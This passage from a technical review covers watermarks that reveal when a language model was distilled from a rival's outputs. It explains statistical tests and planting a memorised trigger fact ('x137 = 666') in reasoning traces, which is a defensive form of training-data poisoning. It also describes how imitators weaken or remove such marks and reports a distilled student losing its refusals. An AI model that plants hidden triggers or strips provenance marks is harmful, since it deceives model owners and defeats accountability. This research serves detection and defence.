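The owner can train a set of innocent models and see where the suspect falls among them, instead of assuming a rate. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, did this using the suspect's similarity to the teacher instead of a watermark. They trained 50 copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen model's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers that did not come from Qwen. Each copy trained on a random half of the same 500 questions.

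For each question i, they measured how well every model predicted Qwen's reasoning, and fitted one bell curve to the 50 distilled models and another to the 50 independent ones. A suspect with a measurement g then gets the score

λᵢ = log[(height of the distilled curve at g) / (height of the independent curve at g)],

and the sum over all the questions is its total. A positive λᵢ means that the suspect looks more like a distilled model on that question. Single questions were nearly useless. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they identified fewer than 10% of cases. The totals separated the two groups perfectly.

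The p-value is (1 + the number of the 50 independent models that score at least as high as the suspect)/(50 + 1), so it can't go below 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching a p-value of 0.001 would take at least 999 independent models, which few owners could afford to train. Chen and Du's reference models started from the same base model as the suspects and had the same training. A real suspect's training is usually secret, and an innocent model that differs from all 50 could get an unusual score for reasons unrelated to copying.

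### Ranking the real key among decoys

New keys are much cheaper than new models. The owner draws D decoy keys at random, in the same way as it drew the real one, and never uses them for marking. It then scores the suspect's answers under every key and calculates

p-value = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (D + 1).

If two of 99 decoys score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is 3/100. If none of 999 does, it is 0.001, the lowest value possible with that many decoys.

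If a suspect has learned nothing about the real key, that key is a random draw like the decoys and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds even if the owner doesn't know how often innocent models write "great". The suspect's habits and repetitions affect every key's score, so they don't give the real key an advantage.

The ranking also corrects for repeated words automatically. Suppose the suspect's answers contain 40 listed words that come from only eight pairs of synonyms, and all 40 are favourites. A binomial test at a rate of one-half gives a one-sided p-value below one in a trillion. But there are only 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose a favourite from each of eight pairs, so about one decoy in 256 will have the same favourites as the real key and tie with it. However many decoys the owner draws, the p-value will stay near 0.004. A p-value of one in a million would require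 words from about 20 different pairs.

For synonym marks, scoring a decoy key requires only recounting the same words with a different set of preferred synonyms, so a million decoys would be practical. Other methods need more computation. The detector in *Watermark Basins* needs new text from the teacher for every key, which takes about 27 minutes per key on one graphics card. A thousand keys take about 450 hours, and a million would take about 450,000 hours.

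The guaranteed false-positive rate is an average over random keys, and a particular key can be much worse. *Watermark Basins* treated each of 1,000 keys as the real one and tested it on 43 clean models at three settings of randomness. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of these 129 cases. One key in ten flagged 9.9% or more, and the worst flagged between 23% and 26%, depending on how many preceding tokens the watermark used. Chance explains part of this, since even if all 1,000 keys were good, the worst would be expected to flag up to 13.5%.

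The rest probably comes from habits that innocent models share. If nearly all of them prefer "great", a key that favours "great" will rank high for nearly all of them. Testing the key on innocent models before using it would catch the worst cases. But the owner should then select the decoys in the same way, or the real key is no longer a random draw from the same set as the decoys.

### Testing many models with many keys

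The more tests an owner runs, the more likely it is that at least one will flag an innocent model. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. *ByteMark* (2026) applies it to a verifier who doesn't know which tokenizer produced a text and so tries several. With K tests, each at a threshold of α/K, the chance of at least one false positive is at most K × α/K = α. The tests needn't be independent, but each p-value must be accurate on its own.

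Suppose an owner has used five keys over time and checks 1,000 models for each, making 5,000 tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 1%, it needs a p-value threshold of 0.01/5,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. Ranking the real key against 999 decoys can't give a p-value below 0.001, so the owner would need about half a million decoys. The stricter threshold also means missing more real copies. An owner with outside evidence against one company can avoid most of these problems by testing only that company's model.

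He and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a lower p-value indicates that the tested model is "less likely to be innocent". That is reasonable when comparing two models that are otherwise alike. But when copies are rare, most of the models that the test flags can still be innocent, as in the earlier example of screening 1,000 models. This can happen even with a threshold of 0.001 if only one model in 1,000 is a copy and the test misses a fifth of the copies.

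### Marked text on the open web

The accusation can be wrong even when the p-value is accurate and extremely small. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* tests whether the suspect trained on the teacher's outputs, but a positive result doesn't show how the suspect got them. Customers post a chatbot's answers online, where other companies collect them along with other text. The paper mentions that people hired to write training examples have used ChatGPT to write them, so a company can pay for human writing and receive a rival's marked text. A developer might also download a public dataset without knowing which model produced it.

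Decoy keys don't protect against this kind of mistake, because only the real key's watermark is in the web text. Comparing the suspect with recent reference models would help more. If models from several unrelated companies show the same faint trace, it more likely came from the web than from all of them secretly copying.

The strength of the trace also gives some indication of whether the copying was deliberate. The *Watermark Basins* detector did no better than chance when 10% or less of a student's 1,900 training examples came from the marked teacher, so a few stray answers would be unlikely to trigger it. But it would also miss an imitator who diluted the marked data to that level. The earlier open-weight test can detect a 5% share, so it is better at catching careful imitators but more likely to flag accidental exposure. Any one chatbot's share of a web crawl is probably far below 5%,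 but it could be higher in a small dataset bought from contractors. To show deliberate copying, the owner would also need other evidence, such as account records of bulk queries from the suspect's company.

### How small a p-value should be

In the CATER paper, He and colleagues suggested a threshold of one in a million. This would rule out most false accusations due to chance, and it is strict enough for an owner who tests a few thousand models. But it does not protect against a wrong expected rate. If innocent models use the favourites 70% of the time and the owner assumes 50%, a typical innocent model will have 112 hits among 160 listed words and a p-value below 10⁻⁶, and collecting more text will lower the p-value further.

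Such a low false-positive rate is also hard to confirm. *TANGO* (2026), a watermark for models that write by filling in masked tokens, had no false positives in 500 unmarked texts. With 95% confidence, that shows only that the true rate is below 0.74%. Confirming a rate below one in a million at the same confidence level would take about 3.7 million unmarked texts with no false positives. Owners can find that many texts, but they can't find enough independently trained models to check a test of suspect models in the same way.

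*Beyond Dataset Watermarking* objects to p-values for a different reason, that understanding them takes some knowledge of statistics. It instead reports a success rate, the share of prompts for which the watermark appears with the trigger and is absent without it. A judge would find a success rate of 100% easier to follow than a p-value of 10⁻⁶.

A success rate can also mislead. When the same researchers adapted CodeMark to models that summarise Python programs, one mark had a success rate of 46%, but the marked model also produced the watermark for 40% of prompts that contained no trigger. To interpret the 46%, a reader would need to know how often the watermark appeared only when the trigger was missing, because the two rates would be about equal if the trigger had no effect. The success rate also doesn't reflect the number of prompts, so three successes out of three and 300 out of 300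 both count as 100%.

An owner can make the evidence easier to read by reporting plain counts for both the suspect and the models it is compared with. For example, the suspect might have used the favoured word in 33 of 40 places, while 50 models trained without the owner's outputs used it in 20 places on average, and none used it in more than 28.

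## 2023 to 2026: Biased tokens and how students inherit them

A synonym watermark can mark few words. In the CATER experiments, about 4 words in every 1,000 carried a mark, so a 200-word answer would usually contain one marked word or none. In 2023, researchers began to mark nearly every token instead, by biasing the model's choice from its whole vocabulary as it writes. This avoids most mistakes like "a outstanding deal", because a model that has just written "a" gives "outstanding" a very low score. Liu and colleagues' survey of text watermarking also notes that text marked during generation is often more natural than text edited afterwards.

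The best-known method of this kind comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It needs no dictionary. For each new token, the API goes through these steps:

1. It takes the model's scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary.
2. It hashes the previous token together with the secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
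3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
4. The API adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token.
5. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token.

The split looks random, but the same previous token always gives the same green list. Anyone with the key can therefore work out which tokens in a text were green.

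Step 4 multiplies the probability of each green token by e^δ before the API rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, as *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains. If δ is 2, the factor is about 7.4. Suppose a model gives "great" 20% and "excellent" 15% after "The food was", and only "excellent" is green. If green tokens have 25% of the probability in total, "excellent" rises to 43% and "great" falls to 8%.

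When only one token is right, the bias does much less harm than GINSEW's wave. If "America" has a 99% probability after "the United States of" and a quarter of the vocabulary is green, the API will output a different token about 2% of the time, compared with 15% under GINSEW.

To test a text of T tokens, the owner counts the green ones, g, and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The score z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the count expected in unmarked text. With γ = 0.25, 200 unmarked tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the owner finds 90, z is 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which happens by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The exact binomial formula is safer for very small probabilities. It gives 90 green tokens a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 20 times the value that a z of 6.5 implies.

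A stricter version in the same paper bans red tokens altogether. It can mark any text of at least 16 tokens, because when half the vocabulary is green, 16 green tokens out of 16 give a z of exactly 4. But whenever "America" was on the red list, the model would have to write something else. The softer version still allows "America", but its strength depends on entropy, so an answer full of fixed phrases and formulas will carry only a faint mark.

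Some versions skip the hashing and use one green list for the whole text. This makes the mark simpler to test and much easier for a student to learn. A single list also has the same weakness as fixed synonyms, because the green tokens become more common everywhere and an imitator can look for them by counting.

### Watermarks that average out

A green list changes how often the teacher uses each token, which lowers the quality of the text. A distortion-free watermark preserves the probability that the model gave each token, but only when averaged over all possible keys.

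Google's SynthID-Text, the watermark in its Gemini models, does this by holding a tournament between tokens. Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 60% and "excellent" 40%, with no other candidates. The key and the preceding tokens determine a random bit, 0 or 1, for each word. The API draws two words according to their probabilities and keeps the one with the higher bit, or either one if the bits are equal.

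- If only "excellent" has a 1, "great" wins only when the API draws it twice, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time.
- If only "great" has a 1, it loses only when the API draws "excellent" twice, so it wins 84% of the time.
- If both words have the same bit, "great" wins 60% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

A quarter of all keys give the first result, a quarter the second and half the third. The average for "great" is 0.25 × 36% + 0.25 × 84% + 0.5 × 60% = 60%, the same as its original probability. But the winning word has a bit of 1 in 62% of cases, compared with 50% in unmarked text. The owner can count these 1s the same way as green tokens. In practice the tournament has several rounds, each with its own bits, which strengthens the mark.

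Another distortion-free method, Gumbel-max, comes from Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner, who developed it for OpenAI. The key and the preceding tokens give every token v a random number rᵥ between 0 and 1. The API then writes the token with the highest value of

rᵥ^(1/pᵥ),

where pᵥ is the model's probability for that token. If "great" has p = 0.6 and r = 0.5, it scores 0.31. If "excellent" has p = 0.4 and r = 0.7, it scores 0.41, so the API writes "excellent".

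Over many random numbers, each token is still chosen in proportion to its probability. This is because the token with the highest score has the lowest value of −ln(rᵥ)/pᵥ, which behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵥ. The chance that one of several such events comes first is its rate divided by the total rate. Here the rates add up to 1, so each token's chance is pᵥ. To test a text, the owner adds up −ln(1 − r) over its tokens. The average is 1 per token in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

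Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out the main drawback of Gumbel-max in *TextSeal*, which presents a watermark from Meta. Once the key has fixed the random numbers, the choice of each token is fixed too, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. The model can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated phrase brings back the same random numbers.

*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) compared these methods by having Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, write 200-token continuations of news articles. The table gives the share of texts that the test flagged at a 1% false-positive rate, the perplexity of the text, and the share of three-token sequences that were repeats.

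| Watermark | Flagged | Perplexity | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 6.55 | 1% |
| Green list, weaker | 88.6% | 7.09 | 2% |
| Green list, stronger | 99.6% | 8.14 | 1% |
| Gumbel-max | 98.8% | 6.56 | 14% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.4% | 6.73 | 3% |

A student can learn a "distortion-free" watermark because the distortion cancels out only when averaged over keys, and an owner normally uses one key for a long time. If that key gives "excellent" the only 1 after "The food was", customers will get "excellent" 64% of the time instead of 40%. A student that trains on enough of their answers will learn to use it 64% of the time too.

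### Why short contexts transfer best

A model trained on text learns which tokens tend to follow which contexts. Whether it picks up a watermark therefore depends largely on how often it sees the same tokens favoured after the same context.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, measured this with Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student. The watermarked teacher wrote 640,000 passages of 256 tokens, about 164 million tokens, and the student trained on them once. The student then wrote 5,000 passages of 200 tokens without any watermarking code. The table gives the median p-value across these passages, each tested on its own. A quarter of the vocabulary is green. "Context" is the number of preceding tokens that the API hashes.

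| Watermark | Context | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 |
| Green list, δ = 1 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.02 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

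The length of the context has a large effect on the watermark in the student's text but little effect in the teacher's. With no context there is only one green list, and the student learns it from every token in the training data. With a context of one token there are 32,000 lists, one for each token in Llama 2's vocabulary, and each applies to about 5,000 training tokens on average. With two tokens there are about a billion lists, one for each pair, and most pairs never occur in the data. The student can still learn the lists that follow common pairs such as "of the", which is probably why its median p-value was 0.1 and not 0.5.

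The same problem kept the student models in He and colleagues' work from learning Google's 2011 hashes of three-word runs. It also made CATER's rules harder to learn when they depended on more neighbouring words.

A p-value of 0.1 from a single passage is weak evidence, corresponding to about 58 green tokens out of 200 where chance would give 50. Twenty passages with the same excess would have a combined p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, if they were independent and the key had no bias of its own. More training also helps. When Gu and colleagues trained another student, which matched the teacher's probabilities, for five times as long on more data, the median p-value for a two-token context fell from 0.1 to 0.012. They saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off.

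Gumbel-max with a two-token context did much better than the green list with the same context. It has a stronger effect on each choice, and it made the teacher repeat itself. About 34% of the three-token sequences in the teacher's text were repeats, compared with 3% for the unmarked model, so the student trained on the same marked phrases repeatedly. The student became just as repetitive as the teacher. Few customers would pay for such text, so this result is a poor guide to what an owner could achieve with a usable product.

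The green list also lowered the quality of the students' text, whether or not they learned the list well. With δ = 2, their text had a perplexity of 19 to 20, compared with 11.8 for the original model. Even the student that barely learned the two-token lists scored 19.8. It had probably learned that the teacher often picks unlikely words, without learning which ones.

Gu and colleagues also tested a method in which the random numbers depend on a token's position in a long secret sequence rather than on the tokens before it. Students trained on this text reached the lowest p-value the test could give, 1 in 10,000, even when an answer could begin at any of 256 points in the sequence. So a student can learn a mark that doesn't depend on the preceding tokens, if the same pattern repeats often enough.

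An inherited mark can cause text to be attributed to the wrong model. Gu and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, another open model, on marked answers from Llama 2-Chat, with refusals removed. On a set of harmful questions, the teacher gave no harmful answers, while the student gave them 71% of the time. The median p-value of those harmful answers was 0.002, so the test would often attribute them to the teacher. Similarly, in a dispute over copying, a developer's model could inherit a faint version of the owner's mark from the imitator's outputs, even if the developer had never used the owner's API.

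### Replaying marked text through an open model

An owner who has the suspect model's weights can test it without having it generate text. The owner feeds it a marked text, records the token it ranks as most likely to come next at each position, and scores those predictions with the key. A student's predictions should be green more often than chance, which is the most that would be expected from a model that never trained on marked text.

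*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* introduced this test for language models in 2024, taking the word "radioactive" from earlier research on marked images. It is the test that detected a 5% share of marked instructions. Open weights help in several ways. The replayed text contains contexts that the teacher marked, many of which the student may have trained on but might rarely use in its own answers. The owner also gets the student's most likely next token every time, rather than a random draw. Models read text much faster than they write it, so the owner can score millions of predictions.

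*TextSeal* applies the test to the step-by-step reasoning of a stronger model, the kind of data that imitators now want most. The TextSeal watermark is based on Gumbel-max but switches at random between two keys, using the second for about one token in ten, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and had no clear preference in the rest.

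For the distillation test, Sander and colleagues collected 5,000 mathematics problems that the student, Qwen2.5-3B, could not solve. They had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write marked solutions and kept only those that were complete, correct and not too repetitive. The student trained on these solutions three times. They repeated the procedure with two other watermarks and with unmarked solutions. All the watermarks used a context of three tokens. They measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the student scored 64.5% before training.

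| Watermark | Solutions kept | Student's accuracy | Student's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 75.5% | not given |
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 78.8% | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 79.9% | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 75.2% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The watermark did not make the solutions worse training data. The student trained on solutions marked with TextSeal gained 15.4 percentage points, compared with 11 for the student trained on unmarked solutions. When Sander and colleagues trained every student on the same number of solutions, or the same amount of text, the difference shrank to about two points, so marking probably neither helped nor hurt.

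TextSeal reports a best p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, from a test that gives more weight to the student's less certain predictions. Without the weights, the p-value is 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴. But a table in the appendix gives the value shown above, about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, for what appears to be the same student and the same weighted test, and the paper does not explain the difference. Any of these p-values would be overwhelming evidence if the test's assumptions held.

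The table leaves out a more important number, the result for the student trained on unmarked solutions. The test scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million distinct predictions for each student. With that many, even a slight bias toward the key's tokens in models that never trained on watermarked text would produce a tiny p-value. Sander and colleagues chose keys that behaved well on unmarked text and scored each combination of context and prediction only once. The missing result would show directly whether these precautions were enough.

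The set-up also favours the owner, who replays the same solutions that the student trained on. The owner of a real API could do this only if it had kept the answers it gave to customers and knew which customer to suspect. Otherwise it would have to replay other marked text, of which the student would have memorised less.

Still, the result for SynthID-Text matters because Google already uses that watermark. It also shows how much detection depends on the test. In Gu's experiment, the student trained on Gumbel-max text with a three-token context showed weaker evidence of the watermark, with a median p-value of 0.006 for 200-token passages, although it had trained on far more text than these students. Much of the disagreement about whether students inherit watermarks probably comes from such differences in access, context length and the amount of text tested.

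All these marks get weaker as models become more certain of the next token. Sander and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has already made the output of modern reasoning models less varied, which leaves less room for a watermark to influence the choice of tokens. The problem is likely to be worst in mathematics and code.

### Marks in released weights and in existing text

The methods so far work only if the owner controls how the model picks its tokens. If the owner publishes the weights, users can leave the watermark out. MarkTune puts the bias into the weights, so ordinary sampling produces marked text.

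It builds on a method called GaussMark. The owner adds a small amount of random noise, ξ, to some of the model's weights and keeps ξ as the key. To test a text, it takes the original model and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that text more likely. The score is

ψ = (ξ · gradient) / (σ × length of the gradient),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the text came from the model with the noise, its gradient should point slightly towards ξ. If the text has nothing to do with ξ, the score follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

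MarkTune then trains the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for text with a high score and penalising it if it gets worse at predicting good human writing. For Llama 2 7B, this raised the share of marked passages that the test detected from 71.2% to 98.2%, at almost the same perplexity.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a student on the MarkTune model. Detection, again at a false-positive rate of 1%, fell only from 0.982 for the teacher to 0.916 for the student. Perplexity barely changed, from 6.75 to 6.81. Detection was 0.582 for a student of a green-list teacher on the same kind of text, although that teacher used a fairly gentle watermark setting.

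This is the best case for inheritance. The student started as an unmarked copy of Llama 2 7B, the model the teacher was made from, and learned from the teacher's full probabilities. An imitator who buys answers from an API sees only text and will often start from a different model. Zhao and colleagues also did not test smaller students, in which GINSEW's mark faded. Their result is more relevant to an owner who has released a model's weights and wants to know whether someone distilled the model.

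People who don't run a model can also use token watermarks. A publisher can use a language model to rephrase a document and add the watermark during generation. Fernandez and colleagues studied this in December 2025, mainly to protect documents and detect whether someone had trained a model on them.

It worked fairly well on novels. One rephrased passage of *A Christmas Carol* had a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and scored 0.904 out of 1 for similarity in meaning. But the rephrasing lost Scrooge's pun about the ghost, changing "more of gravy than of grave" to "more of gristle than of flesh". Few novelists would accept that kind of change, though a publisher of manuals might.

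Long documents need to go through the model in pieces. When Fernandez and colleagues gave it 4,000 tokens at once, it began to summarise, and its output was only 70% as long as the original. With pieces of 500 tokens, the output was 86% as long and the watermark was far stronger, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹⁸ instead of 10⁻²⁵.

Watermarks were much harder to detect in code. With a Llama model of 70 billion parameters, at least 90% of the rephrased programs still passed their tests, but the watermark test detected practically none of them at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a high randomness setting, the test detected 29% of the working programs, but only 71% of the programs still worked. The larger model concentrates more probability on a single token at each step, so the watermark can influence fewer choices. These tests measured the watermark in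 the rephrased text itself, where it is strongest, and a student trained on that text would show less of it.

### Planting something for the student to remember

Token watermarks spread a faint bias over the whole text and depend on students learning it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) instead plant one odd fact that a student is likely to memorise.

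The owner chooses a trigger and a target, such as "x137" and "666". After the teacher solves a problem, a second language model rewrites the teacher's reasoning to include "x137 = 666" somewhere inconspicuous, without changing the steps or the final answer. The owner does this for 10% of answers. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the prompt "x137 =" and checks whether the reply is 666.

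This resembles CodeGenGuard's secret trigger, but it works through an API because the API puts both the trigger and the target into its answers. The imitator collects them through normal use.

Ma and colleagues compared the method with older watermarks on GSM8K. Each cell below gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the test classified a model as a copy, first with 5 queries and then with 20. The false alarm rates were measured on the same three models before distillation. VIA inserts the same equation directly and wraps other text around it.

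| Watermark | Llama 8B copy | Llama 3B copy | Qwen 1.5B copy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed synonyms | 94; 100 | 95; 100 | 99; 100 | 76–80; 99–100 |
| GINSEW | 1; 6 | 1; 4 | 1; 8 | 1–2; 7–16 |
| Green list | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 39; 88 | 0; 0–1 |
| VIA | 77; 100 | 27; 52 | 84; 100 | 0; 0–2 |
| Rewritten reasoning | 100; 100 | 55; 99 | 98; 100 | 0; 0–2 |

The synonym test is worthless here because, with 20 queries, it flagged innocent models almost every time. This is to be expected, since the test is based on the assumption that innocent models use each of three synonyms equally often. GINSEW did no better than chance.

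The green list rarely raised a false alarm, but it never detected either Llama copy. The test was harsh, since the students trained on at most about 5 million tokens, compared with 164 million in Gu's experiment, and the owner had only 5 or 20 answers to examine. Mathematics also leaves little room for biased word choice. The green list lowered the teacher's accuracy from 88.8% to 71.2%, whereas the rewritten answers were correct 91% of the time, because the second model sometimes fixed the teacher's mistakes.

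For an owner who can make only a few queries, a planted fact is clearly the better choice. It is also easy to explain in court, because people who don't understand z-scores can still see why it is suspicious that a rival's model completes "x137 =" with the owner's secret number.

Even with no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 3%, and the trials covered only three innocent models. None of those had trained on a teacher's unmarked reasoning, which would have been a fairer comparison. Tests with 20 queries did produce a few false alarms, perhaps because people, and models trained on their writing, often choose the number 666. A long random number would be safer. Ma and colleagues also tried planting "My teacher = Canada Goose", which worked about as well and would be harder to guess.

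The method also affects honest customers. One in ten of them gets an irrelevant equation in the middle of the reasoning, which may confuse them. An imitator may also notice it, because about 500 answers in a training set of 5,000 would contain the same equation, with no connection to the problems. Ma and colleagues tested a filter that deletes three tokens on either side of every equals sign. The mark remained detectable, and the Llama 8B student's accuracy fell from 72.7% to about 20%. But an imitator who searched for equations that recur across unrelated problems could delete "x137 = 666" and keep the rest of the mathematics.

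## 2024 to 2026: What weakens an inherited mark, and how owners look for it

An imitator who finds a planted equation can delete it, but a token watermark has no single part to delete. It weakens gradually, and how much depends on the watermark's design, the data the imitator mixes in and what happens to the student model after training. Whether an owner can still detect it also depends on the test.

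An owner who sees only the suspect's answers usually tests them by counting favoured tokens. In the version from *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, the owner counts them only after contexts that occur in the teacher's marked text, because a student can't have learned which tokens to favour after contexts it never saw. In one trial, this filter lowered the p-value from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² after 75,000 tokens.

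### Where counting tokens fails

The count works well only with short contexts. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 200,000 questions and answers from a marked chatbot with 9 billion parameters and trained Llama-7B on them. The table gives the median p-value for a million tokens of the trained model's text.

| Preceding tokens hashed | Green list | SynthID-Text |
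|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰²⁸ |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The students learned the bias mainly for contexts that were common in the training data. When a context made up less than about 1 in 20,000 of the total, their choices were close to those of an unmarked model.

The 0.58 for SynthID-Text may understate how much of the mark the student inherited. Without any watermark, the same test gave 0.99, when an accurate test would usually give something near 0.5. The key probably disfavoured some common word sequences, so an inherited mark would have had to overcome that bias to be detected. Ranking the key against decoys would have corrected for this.

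The owner's choice of prompts also affects the strength of the evidence. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* trained a student on marked English text and had it continue Wikipedia articles in five languages. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but ranged from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² in the other four languages, which share few word sequences with English.

Collecting more answers doesn't always help either. In the *Watermark Basins* experiments, the token count detected the most students at around 500,000 tokens and fewer as more tokens were added. The additional answers contained mostly contexts that the students hadn't learned, and repeats of contexts they had learned don't count.

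### Comparing gradients instead of tokens

*Watermark Basins*, which Meta researchers published in October 2026, introduces a test that doesn't depend on finding the same contexts again. It compares what a model would learn from the suspect's answers with what it would learn from the teacher's. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a subject in which the suspect seems to compete, such as mathematics, and collects the suspect's answers to 1,900 questions. It also has the teacher answer 512 other questions under the real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys.
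2. It feeds every answer to a small clean model, called the probe, whose weights stay fixed. For an answer y to a question x, it computes the gradient ∇ log p(y | x), the direction in which the probe's weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. It then averages the gradients of the suspect's answers, and those of the teacher's answers under each key.
3. It removes the directions that clean models share. To find them, it collects answers from 43 models that never trained on marked text and picks out the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most.
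4. It measures the angle between what is left of the suspect's gradient and what is left of each key's gradient, then ranks the real key among the decoys.

In symbols, if the columns of U are the 100 shared directions, steps 3 and 4 are

Δ̃ = Δ − UUᵀΔ and S(k) = cos(Δ̃ₛ, Δ̃ₖ),

where Δₛ is the suspect's average gradient and Δₖ is the teacher's under key k. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite.

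Step 3 is necessary because every solution to a maths problem pushes the probe towards writing like a maths solution. Suppose a gradient had only two numbers, the first for mathematical style and the second for the key. The suspect's gradient is (10, 1), the real key's is (10, 2) and a decoy's is (10, −1). The suspect's cosine is 0.995 with the real key and 0.980 with the decoy, which are nearly the same. Removing the first number changes these cosines to 1 and −1.

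Real gradients are far noisier, and the shared directions can also favour particular keys. Without step 3, one key in twenty flagged at least 38% of clean cases, although the nominal false-positive rate was 5%.

### Twenty-four kinds of student

To test the method, the researchers had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write maths solutions marked with the TextSeal watermark. They fine-tuned 24 models on 1,900 of these solutions, making 50 students of each kind for each context length. The table gives the percentage of students that each test caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the gradient test catches a student only if the real key outranks all 999 decoys. Each cell lists the gradient test first and the token count second. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, for students trained with three-token contexts.

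| Student | Accuracy | One-token context | Three-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 89.9% | 100; 2 | 92; 0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 87.0% | 74; 5 | 24; 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 84.4% | 100; 42 | 66; 4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.6% | 98; 16 | 34; 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Base | 5.9% | 7; 88 | 0; 0 |
| SmolLM2-135M-Base | 1.3% | 2; 0 | 4; 0 |
| All 24 | | 79; 29 | 45; 1.3 |

*Watermark Basins* argues that the gradient test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so an imitator can evade it only by giving up the ability it wanted to copy. The results for the smallest models fit this claim. But Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the problems, and the gradient test still missed three-quarters of its students with three-token contexts. The token count did much better than the gradient test on one model, Gemma-2-2B, whose students could hardly do the maths.

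Detection also depended on the teacher. With three-token contexts and the same threshold, the gradient test caught all the students of Llama-3.1-8B, 91% of those of QwQ-32B, 88% of those of the DeepSeek model and 30% of those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The token count caught 64%, 42%, 1% and 2%, respectively. The token count relies on repetition, and the students of gpt-oss repeated only 65% of their two-word contexts, compared with 92% for Llama's. All the students were copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. The largest teacher was the hardest to protect, which is a poor sign for owners of larger models.

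All of these results come from mathematical reasoning tasks and student models with at most 8.2 billion parameters. Even within mathematics, detection depends on how close the owner's test questions are to the student's training data. The researchers tested 100 students on subjects increasingly far from that data, using three-token contexts and a 5% false-positive rate. The gradient test caught 95% of the students on new questions from the same collection, 65% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 22% on GSM8K. It caught 8% on code and 4% on general chat, about what chance would give.

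Detection also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each question. In most of the experiments, the owner used the same system prompt that the imitator had used in training. This caught 88% of the Qwen2.5-3B students at the 0.1% threshold, while a more general prompt caught 45%. The second figure is more realistic, because a real owner would rarely know the imitator's prompt.

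### What an imitator can do without knowing the rule

Some things that weaken a watermark are ordinary choices in training, which an imitator might make without knowing that a watermark exists.

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. At a low temperature, the teacher nearly always picks its most probable token, so the watermark can change fewer of its choices. With three-token contexts and a false-positive rate of 1%, the gradient test caught 99% of students at a temperature of 1 but only 51% when the researchers lowered it to 0.5. Detection by token count fell from 9% to 2%. With one-token contexts, the gradient test still caught every student at the lower temperature. An owner could limit this effect by not letting customers choose the temperature.

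Mixing in unmarked data has a larger effect. The gradient test detects no students when only 10% of the training data is marked, and it needs 75% to detect more than 90% of them. The unmarked solutions here came from the same teacher, so dilution did not make the student worse. A real imitator has to find equally good unmarked data elsewhere.

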